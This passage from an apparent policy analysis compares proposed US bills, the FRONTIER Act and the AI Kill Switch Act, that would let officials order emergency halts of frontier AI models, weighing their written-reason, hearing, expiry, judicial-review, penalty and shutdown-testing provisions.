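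Legislators must also consider how officials will use the power over many years. If the danger is real in one of every five orders like the shutdown in the first row, the average order gains $90 million. If officials become nervous and the danger is real in only one of 20, the average order loses $45 million. Lost trust and political pressure would add to those losses, but nobody has a good way to estimate their dollar value.

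### Would the safeguards work?

Written reasons are the easiest safeguard to provide. Under the FRONTIER Act, even a first, provisional order must describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the restrictions and set a timetable for compliance. If the company could fix the problem, the order must explain how. Congress must receive a copy within three days. In June, Anthropic might have learned from such an order on the first night which fix the government would accept.

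The *AI Kill Switch Act* is weaker here because it sets no deadline for the required report to Congress and does not require the Secretary to give the company reasons. A company that petitions for reconsideration within 48 hours may have to guess which reasons to rebut. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal.

An official can give a respectable written reason for a political order, so written reasons are a safeguard only if someone can test the evidence behind them. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer a hearing at which the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" and hand over all the information that supported the order. The section on hearings makes no exception for classified information, which could lead to a dispute when officials rely on information from spies or foreign governments.

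Both bills allow graded measures. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to suspend one account or one pattern of use. The FRONTIER Act is more flexible because its orders can apply to particular people, purposes or routes of access, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. The Commerce Department could have used such a condition to let Fable 5 return as soon as a new filter passed its tests. Neither bill requires officials to try a narrow measure first, though the word "proportionate" in Lieu's bill comes closest to such a requirement.

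Automatic expiry stops an emergency order from becoming permanent through neglect. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lapses after 45 days at most, and the Secretary cannot issue another on substantially the same facts. The Supreme Court applied a much similar rule to the SEC's trading suspensions in *Sloan*. A final order lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new written finding. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act has no end date.

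A dangerous model can return when a provisional order expires, so a provider might wait instead of repairing the fault. The FRONTIER Act reduces that risk by letting the Secretary replace the order with a final one before it lapses.

Review is the weakest part of the FRONTIER Act. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. Until the Secretary issues a final order, no court may suspend or review the provisional one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A company that requested a hearing on the first day could wait a month before a judge looked at the evidence. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before any ordinary review began. Courts would decide whether that delay is lawful based on the due process cases about prompt hearings.

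The FRONTIER Act gives the developer a somewhat faster option. The developer can apply to the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. But the Secretary issued the order, so lifting it could mean admitting a mistake.

Lieu's bill lists fewer safeguards but may offer quicker access to a judge. The company can go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. A petition to the Secretary does not suspend the order, but nothing in the bill bars the court from suspending it, so the company could apparently ask for a stay on the first day.

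A legislature could combine the faster parts of these designs by letting an official order a halt that expires after, say, four days unless a judge extends it. In the hospital example, the model would be off by Saturday evening and a judge would have until about Wednesday to examine the evidence. A mistaken order would cost at most $120 million, instead of $1.35 billion. None of the three federal texts contains this arrangement, although it resembles a temporary restraining order issued by an official instead of a judge. Four days might be too short for the government to prepare a technical case.

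Penalties determine whether a company obeys in the meantime. A provider that earns $10 million a day from a model could be fined up to twice that for defying an order under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million per violation per day would only offset that provider's revenue, but executives who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison. The Attorney General could also get a court order to enforce the halt without proving irreparable harm.

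Emergency powers enacted in advance don't help if nobody has practised a shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* raises the question of whether companies have ever tested the shutdown procedures that these laws assume. California's report would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. Lieu's bill would require the technical ability to do so, with audits or inspections to check compliance after an order. A test beforehand seems more useful because it could reveal a safeguard that doesn't work, such as Knight Capital's account limit, which turned out not to be connected to anything.

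The federal and state designs could also interfere with each other. The FRONTIER Act would override new state requirements that developers report frontier AI incidents or submit to outside audits, but its list of overridden requirements does not mention emergency shutdowns. California might therefore keep the power to order a halt but lose its own 48-hour reports. State attorneys general could request the federal reports instead, which would partly make up for the loss if those reports arrived quickly.

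Officials might also avoid the safeguards by using a different law. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue at once over an order that broke this rule. But the rule covers only orders issued for that reason, so the Commerce Secretary could resend his June letter, with its concern about foreign military intelligence, and deny that it had anything to do with a catastrophe.
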